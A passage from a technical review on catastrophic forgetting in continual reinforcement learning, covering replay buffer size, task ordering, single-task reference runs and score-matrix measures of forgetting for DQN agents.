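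In *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, the best-known test of a small reservoir, Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on three tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments, cycling through the tasks repeatedly for 900 million frames in all. Their actor-critic method, CLEAR, trains a policy directly alongside an estimate of how good each state is. Half of its training data were new and half came from a reservoir. CLEAR also stored the network's original outputs with each experience and penalised the network for drifting from them, a technique called behavioural cloning.

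The table shows the average reward over the whole of training, so it includes any periods in which the agent had forgotten a task.

| Training | Explore task | Collecting task | Keys task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 29.24 | 8.79 | 19.91 |
| One network in sequence, no replay | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| CLEAR, buffer of 450 million frames | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| CLEAR, buffer of 50 million frames | 30.82 | 7.99 | 18.21 |
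| CLEAR, buffer of 5 million frames | 30.33 | 8.00 | 18.07 |

Cutting the buffer from half of all frames to one frame in 180 barely changed these averages, though the training curves showed slightly more forgetting with the smallest buffer.

This result is encouraging for small buffers, but it does not carry over directly to a DQN. CLEAR uses behavioural cloning, which has no equivalent in a standard DQN, and without it CLEAR's scores with the large buffer fell to 28.66, 7.79 and 16.63. The tasks also repeated, so the agent regularly gained new experience on each one. In a sequence that visits each task once, the agent would have only the stored samples to limit forgetting of earlier tasks.

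More recent research has found a problem with reservoirs that particularly affects Q-learning. The target for a stored transition uses the estimated value of its next state. A first-in-first-out buffer usually also holds the transition that follows, so the agent trains on that value too. A reservoir that picks transitions one at a time will usually have discarded the following transition. Interference can then shift the value with nothing to correct it, and the error passes into the target. Panahi and colleagues call such targets "unanchored".

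In one experiment, a Double DQN agent learned to play Pinball, where it steers a ball past obstacles, using a first-in-first-out buffer of 10,000 transitions. Once it played well, it continued learning with a much smaller buffer. When that buffer was a reservoir of single transitions, the agent's performance declined and the errors in its next-state values kept growing, although the task had not changed.

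One remedy, Endpoint Replay, keeps a small first-in-first-out buffer and compresses the transitions that leave it into a chain of longer steps. Each entry in the chain records a state, the total discounted reward over the next ten steps, and the state reached at the end, which is also the start of the next entry. The agent therefore trains on every state that its targets depend on. The agent's performance dipped at first and then recovered.

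CLEAR may have avoided most of this problem because it stored or discarded whole stretches of play, so most next states were also in the buffer. A DQN with a reservoir buffer could do the same.

### A case in which a larger buffer did not help

In *Lifetime Policy Reuse and the Importance of Task Capacity*, Bossens and Sobey (2022) found no benefit from a larger buffer or a reservoir. Their DQN had to balance a pole on a moving cart in 27 versions of the Cartpole task, made by combining three cart masses, three pole masses and three pole lengths. The task changed every 60,000 steps, in random order, for 40.5 million steps. The score was the number of steps the pole stayed up, with a maximum of 200.

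Bossens and Sobey compared a single DQN with sets of DQNs in which each DQN had its own buffer and handled a fixed group of tasks.

| Number of DQNs | Tasks per DQN | Average score over training | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 71.8 | 25.1 |
| 4 | about 7 | 156.2 | 123.2 |
| 9 | 3 | 161.5 | 176.0 |
| 27 | 1 | 147.9 | 179.5 |

The single DQN improved quickly at first and then got steadily worse. Its buffer of 400,000 transitions covered fewer than seven blocks of training, so it usually held data from only about six of the 27 tasks. Bossens and Sobey therefore tried a buffer of two million, which covered 33 blocks, but performance did not improve. A reservoir, alone or combined with a small first-in-first-out buffer, did not help either. They concluded that the replay procedure was not the cause and that one network could not represent good behaviour for so many tasks. They had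 analysed the states in which the pole was about to fall and estimated that the 27 tasks would need about eight networks, which fits the good results with nine.

Some of these tests are weaker than they look. Because the task order was random, a buffer covering 33 blocks would be missing about eight of the 27 tasks on average. Bossens and Sobey also tried a separate store for each task, but they replayed only data from the current task, so this could not have protected the old ones.

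The reservoir is the most informative test because it contained data from every task the agent had seen. Unanchored targets are a possible reason for its failure, although Panahi and colleagues note that they matter less when the buffer contains similar states, as is likely in a task with only four input numbers. The result therefore suggests that something other than missing data limited the agent's performance.

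A limit on what the network could represent may have contributed, but it does not easily explain why the single DQN finished at 25.1. The DQN's input was the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and turning speed, with nothing to indicate which version of the task it was playing, so different versions may have required conflicting values for the same input. However, the DQN had done much better earlier in training with the same network and inputs. By the end it played about as well as chance, since episodes lasted between 10 and 30 steps on average, depending on the task, when Bossens and Sobey had an agent move at random. A single PPO agent with a similar network finished at 58.4.

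The single DQN also trained for 40.5 million steps, compared with about 1.5 million for each of the 27 separate DQNs. Instability or plasticity loss over the longer run could have contributed to the decline. A run with all 27 tasks mixed from the start, scored after 1.5 million steps and again at the end, would help separate these explanations.

The Cartpole and parking results are compatible, because a larger buffer is a promising remedy only if the agent can learn the tasks together. In the parking study's interleaved run, one network learned all the tasks from mixed data, so it was reasonable to expect that keeping old data would help. Bossens and Sobey had no result showing that their DQN could do the same.

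### What a large buffer costs

The most obvious drawback of a larger replay buffer is the memory it needs. At one byte per pixel, an 84 by 84 Atari frame takes about 7 kilobytes, so a million frames take about 7 gigabytes, even if the program stores each frame only once. A buffer for ten tasks of a million frames each would need about 70 gigabytes.

A large buffer also delays the effect of new experience. Zhang and Sutton (2017), in *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay*, give a simple formula for this. If the agent draws one transition per step from a full buffer of size m, the probability that it replays a particular new transition within k steps is

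1 − (1 − 1/m)^k

After 1,000 uniform random draws from the replay buffer, the chance that a given new transition has been sampled at least once is about 63% with a buffer of 1,000 transitions, 9.5% with a buffer of 10,000 and 0.1% with a buffer of a million. If the new transition contains a rare reward, the agent may act for a long time before learning from it.

The delay matters most just after a change of task. If a buffer of capacity B is full of old data, the new task's share after k steps is k/B. After 10,000 steps, that is 10% with a buffer of 100,000 and 1% with a buffer of a million, or about one new transition in every three batches of 32. With a reservoir, the new task's share depends on how much data came before it. If tasks are equally long, the tenth makes up only 10% of the buffer even at the end of its training.

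Rolnick and colleagues inserted an extra task at different points in their sequence and trained one version of CLEAR on replayed data alone. This version learned the extra task less well the later it came. The standard version, which always trained on half new data, learned it equally well at every point. A DQN with a very large buffer may therefore still perform well on old tasks but finish training on each new one further below its single-task score.

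Zhang and Sutton tested buffers of different sizes on three single tasks: a grid world, a lunar landing game and the Atari game Pong. In the grid world, a small neural network learned nothing with a buffer of 100 transitions, learned quickly with 10,000, and failed to find the best solution with 100,000 or more. In the landing game, the best size was 1,000, and agents with 100,000 or more failed to solve the task. Zhang and Sutton proposed adding the latest transition to every batch, which adds almost no computation. This considerably helped agents with large buffers in the grid world and the landing game, but made little difference in Pong. *The Effects of Memory Replay in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) likewise reports that too much or too little memory can slow learning, and proposes adjusting the buffer's size during training.

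Another possible drawback of a large buffer is stale data, collected by earlier and usually worse versions of the agent. In *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) separated the effect of the data's age from the effect of buffer size. They measured the age of the oldest data as the number of network updates since the agent collected it. Enlarging a buffer normally increases this age, but they could keep it constant by having the agent collect more experience between updates.

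"Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay" (Fedus et al., 2020) trained Rainbow agents on 14 Atari games and compared them with the standard agent, which had a buffer of one million transitions and data up to 250,000 updates old. With the maximum age held at 250,000 updates, cutting the buffer to 100,000 transitions lowered the median score by 70%, and enlarging it to ten million raised it by 18.3%. With the buffer held at one million, allowing data up to 2.5 million updates old lowered the score by 56.8%, and limiting the age to 25,000 updates raised it by 16.9%. Larger buffers and fresher data generally helped, but these agents also collected more experience per update, which may account for part of the gain. In two games with very rare rewards, fresher data lowered scores, probably because the agent lost its few examples of success.

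When Fedus and colleagues enlarged the original DQN's buffer from one million to ten million transitions in the ordinary way, its score changed by 0.1%, while the same change raised Rainbow's score by 28.7%. They traced Rainbow's advantage to its use of rewards from several steps in each target. They noted that their DQN result disagrees with Zhang and Sutton, who had found large buffers harmful. The two studies used very different tasks and networks, so both results may be right for their own settings. Neither study changed tasks during training, so a DQN that gains nothing from a larger buffer within one game might still need one to remember that game after switching to another.

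Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, found that a DQN trained on a single Cartpole task forgot least and performed best with a buffer of intermediate size. They measured forgetting by making copies of the agent, training each for 40 more steps, and measuring how far the copies' combined predictions had moved from the original's, rather than by a drop in score. The change was large and erratic with very small buffers. It rose again with very large ones, which the researchers attribute to outdated transitions. This is evidence about how stable a DQN is while it learns, and it does not give the best buffer size for a sequence of tasks.

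### Very small buffers and no buffer

If an agent keeps only a few old transitions but still draws a fixed part of each batch from them, it replays each one very often. Suppose a quarter of every batch of 32 comes from a store of 1,000 old transitions, and the agent updates after every four steps. Over the next million steps, it draws 8 old transitions in each of 250,000 updates, so it uses each one about 2,000 times. With an ordinary full buffer, it would use each transition about eight times. With so much repetition from the small store, the network may fit the stored examples closely without keeping the right values for similar states that are not in the store. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that such overfitting caused the slight extra forgetting with their smallest buffer, from which the agent replayed each stored frame 90 times as often as from the largest.

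Panahi and colleagues reduced this risk by taking only 4 of the 32 transitions in each batch from their compressed store and the other 28 from recent experience. In 12 Atari games, Endpoint Replay with 100,000 stored transitions did better overall than a standard buffer of a million. It did better in six games, equally well in one and slightly worse in five. With 20,000 stored transitions, it did not quite match the large buffer overall but did at least as well in five games. At both sizes, it beat a first-in-first-out buffer of the same total size. Each agent learned a single game, so these results show that a DQN can learn well with far less storage, but they do not measure how much it would forget after a change of task.

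Panahi and colleagues also tested a version of MeDQN, a 2022 method that replaces most of the buffer with a penalty for departing from the target network's values. Their version applied the penalty to randomly generated states instead of stored ones. It did badly in Pinball, where many random combinations of position and speed are impossible.

Streaming methods go further and learn from each transition once, as it arrives. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) describes the constantly changing data as a major difficulty for such methods, but they can still adapt quickly. In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) first trained a simulated four-legged robot in the ordinary way, then changed its situation while it learned without a buffer. In separate tests, a leg stopped working, the floor became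 slippery, and the goals moved. In some of these cases, streaming raised the robot's success rate by up to 90% over the original policy's.

The robot used an actor-critic method rather than a DQN. Vitchutripop and colleagues deliberately left forgetting out of their analysis and did not report whether the robot could still walk normally once its leg worked again. An agent of this kind has no old data after a switch, so it would need another way to protect what it had learned.

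## Setting up the task sequence and the single-task reference runs

Buffer size, task order, the design of the output layer and what happens at each task switch all affect how much a DQN forgets. Some of these choices also determine whether the single-task comparison is fair. It helps to begin with a few trial runs on single tasks, which show whether the agent can learn each task and how many steps it needs. These runs can later serve as reference runs if the settings stay the same.

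### Tasks and their length

A task that an agent cannot learn when trained on it alone is no use for measuring forgetting, because the agent has nothing to forget. Very easy tasks are also of little use, because even a badly damaged network may still score well on them. *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) started from 50 simulated robot-arm tasks and kept ten that were neither too easy nor too hard to learn in a million steps.

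The tasks also need inputs and actions of the same shape. In *COOM*, Tomilin, Fang and colleagues (2023) built eight tasks from the video game Doom and gave them all the same 12 actions. One button fires a weapon in some tasks and makes the agent run faster in others. They acknowledge that this could confuse the agent, both when it learns a task and when it has to remember one.

Each task should last until the score of an agent trained on it alone levels off. Tomilin and colleagues chose 200,000 steps because longer trial runs did not notably improve performance. If a task ends much earlier, the agent is only partly trained when the next one begins, so it has less performance to lose.

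The length of a task also has to suit the size of the replay buffer. Poole and colleagues gave each task 300,000 steps and most of their agents a buffer of 50,000 transitions, so the last data from earlier tasks left the buffer a sixth of the way through the next task. They chose this size to make forgetting more likely. A result from such a design is weak evidence about an agent whose buffer covers several tasks.

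### Task order

Task order can change the results a great deal. *ARROW* reports experiments with six Atari games in one order and then in reverse. The baseline agent, DreamerV3, learns a model of its environment and trains on play simulated by that model. Its average forgetting was 2.26 in the original order and 0.89 in the reversed one, on a scale where 1 is the distance between a random agent and the single-task reference. Its forward transfer, which measures how well an agent learns new tasks compared with the reference, changed from 0.61 to −0.30. DreamerV3 forgot more than the paper's new method in both orders, but neither order's forgetting score describes DreamerV3 in general.

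It is hard to predict from task descriptions which order will be difficult. Graham notes that nobody has yet quantified how forgetting depends on task similarity in reinforcement learning. Wołczyk and colleagues instead trained an agent on one task from every pair, continued on the other, and measured how much the first had helped. They then chose an order with a wide mix of helpful and unhelpful neighbours. This takes 100 two-task runs for ten tasks, before repeats, so it is better suited to a benchmark that many people will use than to a single study.

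Running the sequence forwards and backwards is a precaution that takes less compute. Using a different random order for each seed covers more orders, but it mixes the effect of the order with ordinary variation between runs. Tomilin and colleagues used one fixed order because random orders would have needed far more runs than they could carry out.

Comparisons of forgetting between tasks are unreliable when the task order is fixed. In the Doom sequence, averaged over eight methods, performance on the first task had fallen by 0.38 of its scale by the end, and performance on the seventh had fallen by 0.16. The first task may be easier to forget, or the difference may arise because seven tasks followed it and only one followed the seventh.

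### One pass or repeated cycles

In a single-pass design, the agent trains on each task once. This is the simplest design and usually the right one for measuring how much an agent forgets when it never returns to a task. In a cyclic design, the agent repeats the whole sequence several times.

Poole and colleagues argue for repeating the task sequence because tasks often recur in practice and because some problems take time to appear. They ran a sequence of five tasks four times. One of their DQNs had a buffer large enough for a full cycle, so after the first cycle the buffer always held data from every task. On a set of grid-world rooms, this DQN did well at first and began to forget only in the fourth cycle, so the forgetting would not have appeared in a single pass.

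Cycles also make the tasks easier to compare, because an agent tested on each task just before returning to it has always trained on the same number of other tasks in between. However, later scores reflect both memory and extra practice. In the two-cycle Atari experiment in *ARROW*, the new agent's score at the end of a task's second visit was typically 2.45 times its score at the end of the first. Better use of old knowledge could explain this, but the first visit may also have been too short, since the two visits split the training budget of a single visit.

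### Shared or separate output layers

In a standard DQN, every task uses the same outputs. Kessler and colleagues instead give their agents a separate output layer for each task. Training on a new task then leaves the old task's output layer unchanged, although changes to the shared earlier layers can still interfere with the old task.

Tomilin and colleagues tested how much this matters. Their agents used SAC, as one of the parking agents did, and normally had a separate output layer for each task. A second version had one shared output layer and received the task's number as an extra input. The table gives average performance on the eight Doom tasks, where 0 is the score of a random agent and 1 is the score of a SAC agent trained on the task until it stopped improving.

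| Method | Separate outputs | Shared output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no protection | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| L2, a penalty on all weight changes | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| PackNet, which freezes weights important to old tasks | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| ClonEx-SAC, which imitates stored examples of old behaviour | 0.89 | 0.79 |

Performance fell with every method, and the unprotected agent lost the largest share of its score. For PackNet and ClonEx-SAC, the 95% confidence intervals of the two versions overlap. These scores are averages, so part of each drop may come from poorer learning rather than forgetting.

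The result dates from 2023 and concerns an actor-critic method. More recent work shows that a DQN can do well with a shared output layer, at least on related tasks. Poole and colleagues used a standard DQN network, and their best method, which keeps the network's outputs close to stored Q-values, came near the maximum score in the grid-world rooms by the second cycle.

A shared output layer is suited to measuring how an ordinary DQN forgets. Separate output layers make sense if the tasks call for conflicting values, but the measured forgetting then comes only from the earlier layers and will probably be smaller. Scores from the two designs are not directly comparable because they measure different things.

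Separate layers also require the program to be told which task it is playing, during both training and testing. Sometimes the agent needs this information anyway. In the robot-arm tasks of Wołczyk and colleagues, the input is 12 numbers describing positions, and nothing in it identifies the task. In Catcher, the agent can infer the task from a few successive frames, which show how fast the fruit is falling.

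The single-task comparison becomes misleading if the sequential agent isn't told which task it is doing and cannot work it out. Identical inputs may call for different actions in different tasks, so the agent may fall short of the reference even if it has forgotten nothing. A reference agent sees only one task and never faces this ambiguity.

### What to reset at a switch

The network's weights must carry over because a DQN stores what it has learned in them. Some methods do reset them. Yang, Schukat and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration-Guided Continual Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments*, found that resetting both of their agent's networks was important for good performance, but their method stores old knowledge outside the networks, as sequences of actions.

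Experimenters must choose whether to keep the replay buffer's contents when the task changes. Tomilin and colleagues empty the buffer at every switch, so their ordinary agents train on no old data during a new task. This tests what the weights alone retain, but it would be useless for studying buffer size, because a buffer of any capacity would lose its old data at each switch.

Keeping the buffer can hurt performance at the start of a task. In the grid-world rooms, a DQN's score on the first task sometimes fell while it was training on that task. Poole and colleagues think this happened because its buffer was still full of data from the fifth task, which is very different from the first.

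Emptying the buffer can also slow learning. When Wołczyk and colleagues trained an agent on the same task twice in a row, the first round sometimes helped the second surprisingly little. They traced most of the problem to the loss of the stored data between rounds.

The optimizer usually keeps running averages of past gradients, which reflect the old task for a while after a switch. Resetting them makes the start of each task more like that of a fresh agent, while keeping them is closer to a setting where the agent isn't told that the task has changed. Tomilin and colleagues lower the learning rate during each task and restore it at the start of the next. If it instead fell only once, over the whole sequence, the agent would learn the later tasks slowly and forget the earlier ones slowly, so the schedule would cause the low forgetting.

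The same applies to exploration. If ε (the share of random moves) declines once over ten tasks, the agent hardly explores the tenth, while a reference agent trained only on that task explores it fully. One solution is to restart the schedule at each switch. Denker and Gepperth, who train a wheeled robot on line-following tasks, start ε at 1.0 for the first task and 0.5 for the others, and lower it to 0.2 by the end of each. Poole and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping ε at 0.05 throughout, but this may be too little exploration for a task with rare rewards.

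### Tests and seeds

At a minimum, the agent should be tested on all tasks each time it finishes training on one. Denker and Gepperth test only the tasks that the agent has already trained on. Testing future tasks as well takes little extra time and shows whether earlier training helps with a task before the agent trains on it. Learning should be off during tests, and no test experience should enter the replay buffer.

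More frequent tests show when a loss began, which can help identify its cause. In the parking experiment, the timing of the decline was the main evidence that the buffer had protected the old skill. Frequent tests also reveal when a score collapses and recovers between two task switches.

Each test needs enough episodes. If an agent succeeds in 80% of attempts, the standard error of the rate measured over ten episodes is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or about 13 percentage points, so a fall from 90% to 70% could easily be chance. With 100 episodes, the standard error is 4 points. Tomilin and colleagues run ten episodes per test but average the last ten tests of a task when they calculate forgetting. This gives 100 episodes and smooths out small changes in behaviour between updates.

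Running more episodes does not make up for having too few seeds. A seed fixes the random numbers used throughout a training run, including those that set the initial weights and the exploratory moves, and two runs that differ only in their seeds can have very different results. One method tested by Poole and colleagues had an average return of 0.53 on a grid-world task, but some of its runs did well and others failed completely, so the average described neither group. Poole and colleagues could see this split because they used ten seeds, whereas with three they might have seen only successes.

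The number of runs varies between studies. Denker and Gepperth use three or four, *ARROW* uses five, Poole and colleagues and Tomilin and colleagues use ten, and Wołczyk and colleagues typically use 20. Five runs are enough to detect a near-total collapse, but detecting smaller differences takes more. Plotting each run separately is worthwhile with any number of runs.

### Training the references

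The reference for a task comes from agents that train on nothing else. The procedure is as follows.

1. Create a new network with random weights, an empty buffer and a new seed.
2. Train it on the task for as many steps as the sequence gives to that task, with the same hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, batch size and discount factor).
3. Test it on that task with the same number of episodes, the same time limit and the same share of random moves as in the sequence.
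4. Repeat with other seeds and average the final scores. This average is the reference, S.

In a cyclic design, the length of the single-task reference run depends on which visit is being evaluated. If the agent visits a task four times for 300,000 steps each, a run of 300,000 steps is the reference for the end of the first visit, and a run of 1.2 million steps is the reference for the end of the last.

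The first task in a sequence provides a check that the sequential and single-task runs use the same settings. Until the first switch, the sequential agent is a fresh agent learning a single task, so its score should match the reference apart from chance. If the scores differ by more than the variation between seeds, some setting doesn't match. In Nolle and colleagues' parking experiment, the agents' first 500,000 steps looked the same as in the single-task runs. Using the sequential agent's first-task score as the reference would save runs but remove this check.

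Scores should also be compared with a floor, the score of an untrained agent. In the game CoinRun, the *ARROW* agent trained on that game alone averages 6.09 and a random agent averages 2.78. A score of 3 is therefore only 7% of the way from the floor to the reference, even though it is about half the reference score.

An untrained DQN that always takes the action with the highest Q-value may repeat one move for most of an episode, and it may score lower or higher than a random agent. It is best to test both, using several untrained networks under the usual test conditions, and to state which one serves as the floor.

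The floor and the reference have to be in the same units, but the table of single-task results in *ARROW* appears to mix them. For Ms. Pac-Man, it lists 12.40 for the random agent and 1,540.30 for the trained one. The agents trained on rewards multiplied by 0.05, and the random agent's score makes sense only on that scale. It would equal about 248 points in the game. An agent with 500 points would then be 20% of the way from the floor to the reference, whereas the printed numbers give 32%.

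### Settings that have to match

Differences between the reference and sequential runs in the number of steps, the network, the rewards or the test procedure nearly always bias the comparison. The reference also has an advantage if its score is the best from any point in the run while the sequential agent's score comes from the last test, even if the two agents are equally good.

Tomilin and colleagues train their single-task reference agents with SAC until the agents stop improving, rather than for a fixed number of steps. If the sequence doesn't also give each task enough time, part of the gap between the sequential agent and the reference comes from shorter training. They believe their sequence does give each task enough time.

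A different buffer size is harmless if the reference agent still reaches the highest possible score. Denker and Gepperth trained their references for a set of reaching tasks with a buffer of only 200 transitions, and all reached 100%. But if a reference stops at 70%, its buffer may be the reason. Zhang and Sutton found that a buffer that is too small or too large can slow learning on a single task. The reference score would then be too low, and the sequential agent's shortfall would be underestimated.

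In a study of buffer size, each size needs its own single-task reference runs. Suppose a sequential agent ends at 50% on an old task with a small buffer and 70% with a large one. If the matching references are 70% and 90%, the gap is 20 points for both sizes. The large buffer improved performance on the task in general but did not narrow the gap. If both sizes were compared with the 90% reference, the large buffer would appear to have halved the gap from 40 points to 20.

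Tuning can bias the comparison in either direction. If researchers tune the hyperparameters separately for each reference, the sequential agent still has to use one set for all tasks, so part of the gap comes from sharing settings. If they tune only for the final score in the sequence, they may choose a low learning rate that reduces forgetting but leaves the references half-trained, which makes the gap look small.

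Tuning the hyperparameters on one task and using them for every run is fairer, since the sequential agent and the single-task references then share the same settings. This is harmless if all the references still learn well. If the settings suit the first task but not the fifth, the fifth reference will perform poorly, and a small gap between it and the sequential agent will mean little. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of transfer depends on the hyperparameters, because it compares an agent with a single-task run.

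The single-task runs can also influence training on the sequence. *ARROW* multiplied each Atari game's rewards by a fixed number based on the single-task results, because rewards differed so much in size across the six games that the agent would otherwise have neglected some of them. The reference runs need the same multipliers, and readers should know that the sequential agent benefited from runs on every task before it started.

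### Why the upper bound is not a strict limit

The reference is the average result of one training procedure on one task. A sequential agent is trained by a different procedure and could score higher, since the reference is not a proven upper bound.

In the Doom tasks, ClonEx-SAC learned several tasks better in the sequence than an ordinary SAC agent did from scratch. Tomilin and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to navigation, since nearly every task requires the agent to move around without running into walls. They also compared a sequence of four tasks with the same four at the end of a sequence of eight. With no protection against forgetting, the average score on the four rose from 0.50 to 0.69 when other tasks came first, though each figure had an uncertainty of about 0.2.

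Genuine transfer tends to show early and with most seeds. The sequential agent scores above the floor before it has trained on the task, or improves faster than the reference from the first few tests. Its score should then not be capped at 100% of the reference, because a cap would hide the transfer and any later loss of the extra skill. If the reference catches up in a longer run, earlier tasks made learning faster but did not raise the level that the agent could reach.

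A reference score can also be too low because training was too short, in which case the learning curve is still rising at the end. Training longer on that task in both the sequence and the reference runs fixes this. If that takes too much compute, one can extend only the reference runs and report their scores at both lengths. The score at the matched length is the fair comparison, and the later score shows how much the agent could still improve with more training.

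When exploration depends on luck, some reference runs find the reward and do well, while others level off far below them. This probably happened with the Atari game Frostbite. Of five *ARROW* agents trained on it alone, only one ever came within 15% of the best score. The reference was the median of the five agents' scores at the end of training, so it mostly reflects the weaker runs.

The study measured every agent against these references, which helps explain how DreamerV3 could lose 2.26 times the gap between a random agent's score and the reference score. DreamerV3 did unusually well at Frostbite during the sequence. Using its own single-task runs as the reference might not have helped, because none of its five runs on Frostbite came near the best ARROW run. Its success in the sequence may have come from transfer or lucky exploration, but five seeds are too few to tell.

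The remedy for unlucky reference runs is to run more seeds and report every result. Dropping failed reference runs but keeping failed sequential runs would bias the comparison, as would using the best reference run as the upper bound. If exploration fails often, both the single-task and sequential agents need a better exploration schedule.

A sequential agent's small lead over its reference is often noise. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across seeds, and there are five runs of each kind, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 10 × √(2/5), or about 6 points, so a 5-point lead is no evidence of transfer.

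### Other reference points

Several other scores can stand in for the single-task reference or add to it, but each suits a different question.

| Reference point | Question |
|---|---|
| Joint training | Can one network do all the tasks at once? |
| Human score | Is the agent good at the task by an outside standard? |
| Published score | Does this implementation learn about as well as others? |
| Best score in the same run | How much of its own best performance has the agent lost? |
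| Agent with unlimited memory | How much loss remains when no old data are missing? |

Joint training on a mixture of the tasks is the most useful addition to the single-task runs. If agents do well on each task alone but badly on the mixture, the network may be too small or the tasks may conflict, and keeping old data will not solve either problem. In the parking experiment, switching tasks after every episode gave results close to the single-task ones, which ruled both out.

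The joint agent needs as much practice on each task as the single-task agents had. Ribeiro, Melo and Dias (2019), in *Multi-task Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, trained an actor-critic agent on two Atari games together and compared it with specialists trained on one game each. It came close to the specialist at Space Invaders but not at Demon Attack. Each specialist played 150,000 episodes of its game. The joint agent played 150,000 across both games, and fewer of these were in Demon Attack because its episodes last longer. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest this may explain the shortfall in Demon Attack. They also trained only one agent of each kind, so chance could have contributed.

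Human scores, which some Atari studies use, show whether an agent's play is impressive or useful, but they don't measure what a particular network could have learned in the available steps. A DQN may still beat a person at a game after forgetting half of what it knew about it.

A score from another paper usually reflects a different number of steps, a different version of the game or different test rules, so the gap between it and a sequential agent's score reflects these differences as well as forgetting. Published work is more useful for checking the code. *ARROW* compares the learning curves of its own version of DreamerV3 with those of the original developers' program on four tasks.

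Using the best score from the same run as the reference requires no extra runs, and Poole and colleagues use it to scale their measures of transfer. This makes tasks with different reward sizes comparable, but it can hide an agent's failure to learn a task properly. For example, an agent that peaked at 40% and stayed there would appear to have forgotten nothing. The best of many noisy scores also tends to overestimate the agent's true performance. If an agent's true success rate stays at 80% and it is tested 20 times, with ten episodes per test, there is about a 90% chance that it will score 100% at least once. It will then appear to have lost 20 points.

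An agent that keeps every transition is not missing any data, so any remaining drop in performance must have another cause. Tomilin and colleagues call this method Perfect Memory. It scored 0.89 on both of their four-task Doom sequences, but PackNet scored 0.92 on one of them, so Perfect Memory is not an upper bound. A very large buffer can slow learning on the current task.

Perfect Memory also used over 500 gigabytes on one of the four-task sequences, compared with about 35 for most other methods, and Tomilin and colleagues left it out of the eight-task experiments. Poole and colleagues use the same name for the DQN whose buffer held one full cycle, or 1.5 million transitions. This DQN forgot little in Catcher. In Flappy Bird, it started well but was losing performance by the second or third cycle, although its buffer still held data from every task.

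### The cost of ten tasks and five seeds

Suppose a sequence has ten tasks of 500,000 steps each and is run with five seeds. Each run takes 5 million training steps, so the five runs take 25 million. The single-task references are 50 runs of 500,000 steps, one for each task and seed, which also take 25 million, so adding them doubles the total training.

Testing can take nearly as many steps as training. If each task is tested for 20 episodes of 200 steps, one round of tests on all ten tasks takes 40,000 steps. With a round every 50,000 training steps, a sequence of 5 million training steps needs 4 million test steps. The single-task reference runs need far fewer because each agent is tested on only one task.

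| Part of the experiment | Runs | Training steps | Test steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task sequence | 5 | 25 million | 20 million |
| Single-task references | 50 | 25 million | 2 million |
| Untrained agents | 50 | 0 | 0.2 million |
| Reversed sequence (optional) | 5 | 25 million | 20 million |
| Joint training (optional) | 5 | 25 million | 20 million |

Test steps take less compute than training steps because the network doesn't update, and they are also the easiest to cut. Running full test rounds at the end of each task and smaller ones in between would keep the score matrix accurate and still show roughly when a score began to fall.

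The reference runs are less of a burden than the table suggests. They don't depend on each other, so with enough machines all 50 can finish in the time one run takes, whereas the tasks in a sequence must be trained in order. The same references also serve for every task order. In the Atari part of *ARROW*, each method needed 30 single-task runs and 15 sequential runs across three versions of the sequence. For the *ARROW* agent, each single-task run took about 6 hours and each sequential run about 50, so the references took about 180 hours, a fifth of the total, and the sequences about 750.

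If the budget is still too small, the number of seeds can vary between tasks. Where the first three runs all reach the maximum score, two more will add little, and the time is better spent on tasks with widely varying results. When a sequence contains many similar tasks, reference runs for a sample of them may be enough. Denker and Gepperth use a sequence of 150 line-following tasks and report single-task results for eight. In the default version, average rewards per step ranged only from 1.41 to 1.49.

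They did the same for a series of tasks in which the robot approaches an object and either pushes it or stops in time. Rewards were about 21 to 23 for objects the robot should push and 11 to 12 for objects it should stop for. A sample of reference runs has to include both kinds of task, because a score of 12 is a complete success when the robot should stop but only about half the attainable reward when it should push.

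## Calculating forgetting from the scores

The test results from a task sequence fit into a table with one row per task and one column per stage of training. The single-task runs add two columns, which hold each task's floor and reference score. Nearly every measure of forgetting is calculated from this table.

### The score matrix

Let a(i, j) be the agent's score on task i after it has trained on tasks 1 to j. With T tasks, these scores form the score matrix. The diagonal entries, a(i, i), are the scores right after training on each task, and the last column, a(i, T), contains the final scores. Entries to the left of the diagonal are scores on tasks the agent has not trained on yet. For task i, S_i is the single-task reference and b_i is the floor.

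Here is an invented example with three tasks, in which every score is a success rate in percent.

| Task | Floor b | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 | Reference S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 50 | 30 | 90 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 70 |

The agent learned task 1 as well as the reference agent, then lost most of that ability. It learned task 2 only partly but improved at it while training on task 3. It never learned task 3.

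Papers differ in how they order the two indices. Poole and colleagues put the tested task first, as here. *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025) puts the training task first. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) also puts the training stage first in its definitions, but switches the order in its worked example. A reader who gets the order wrong will mistake scores on future tasks for scores on old ones. Scores on future tasks usually lie near the floor, so a reader can often tell the order by checking which half of the matrix is low.

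### Final performance, forgetting and backward transfer

Average final performance is the mean of the last column:

P = (1/T) Σ a(i, T)

In the example it is (30 + 70 + 20)/3 = 40%. Forgetting on task i is the drop from the end of its own training to the end of the sequence:

F_i = a(i, i) − a(i, T)

This gives 60 points for task 1 and −10 for task 2, where the negative sign means the agent improved. The last task always has zero forgetting because no training follows it.

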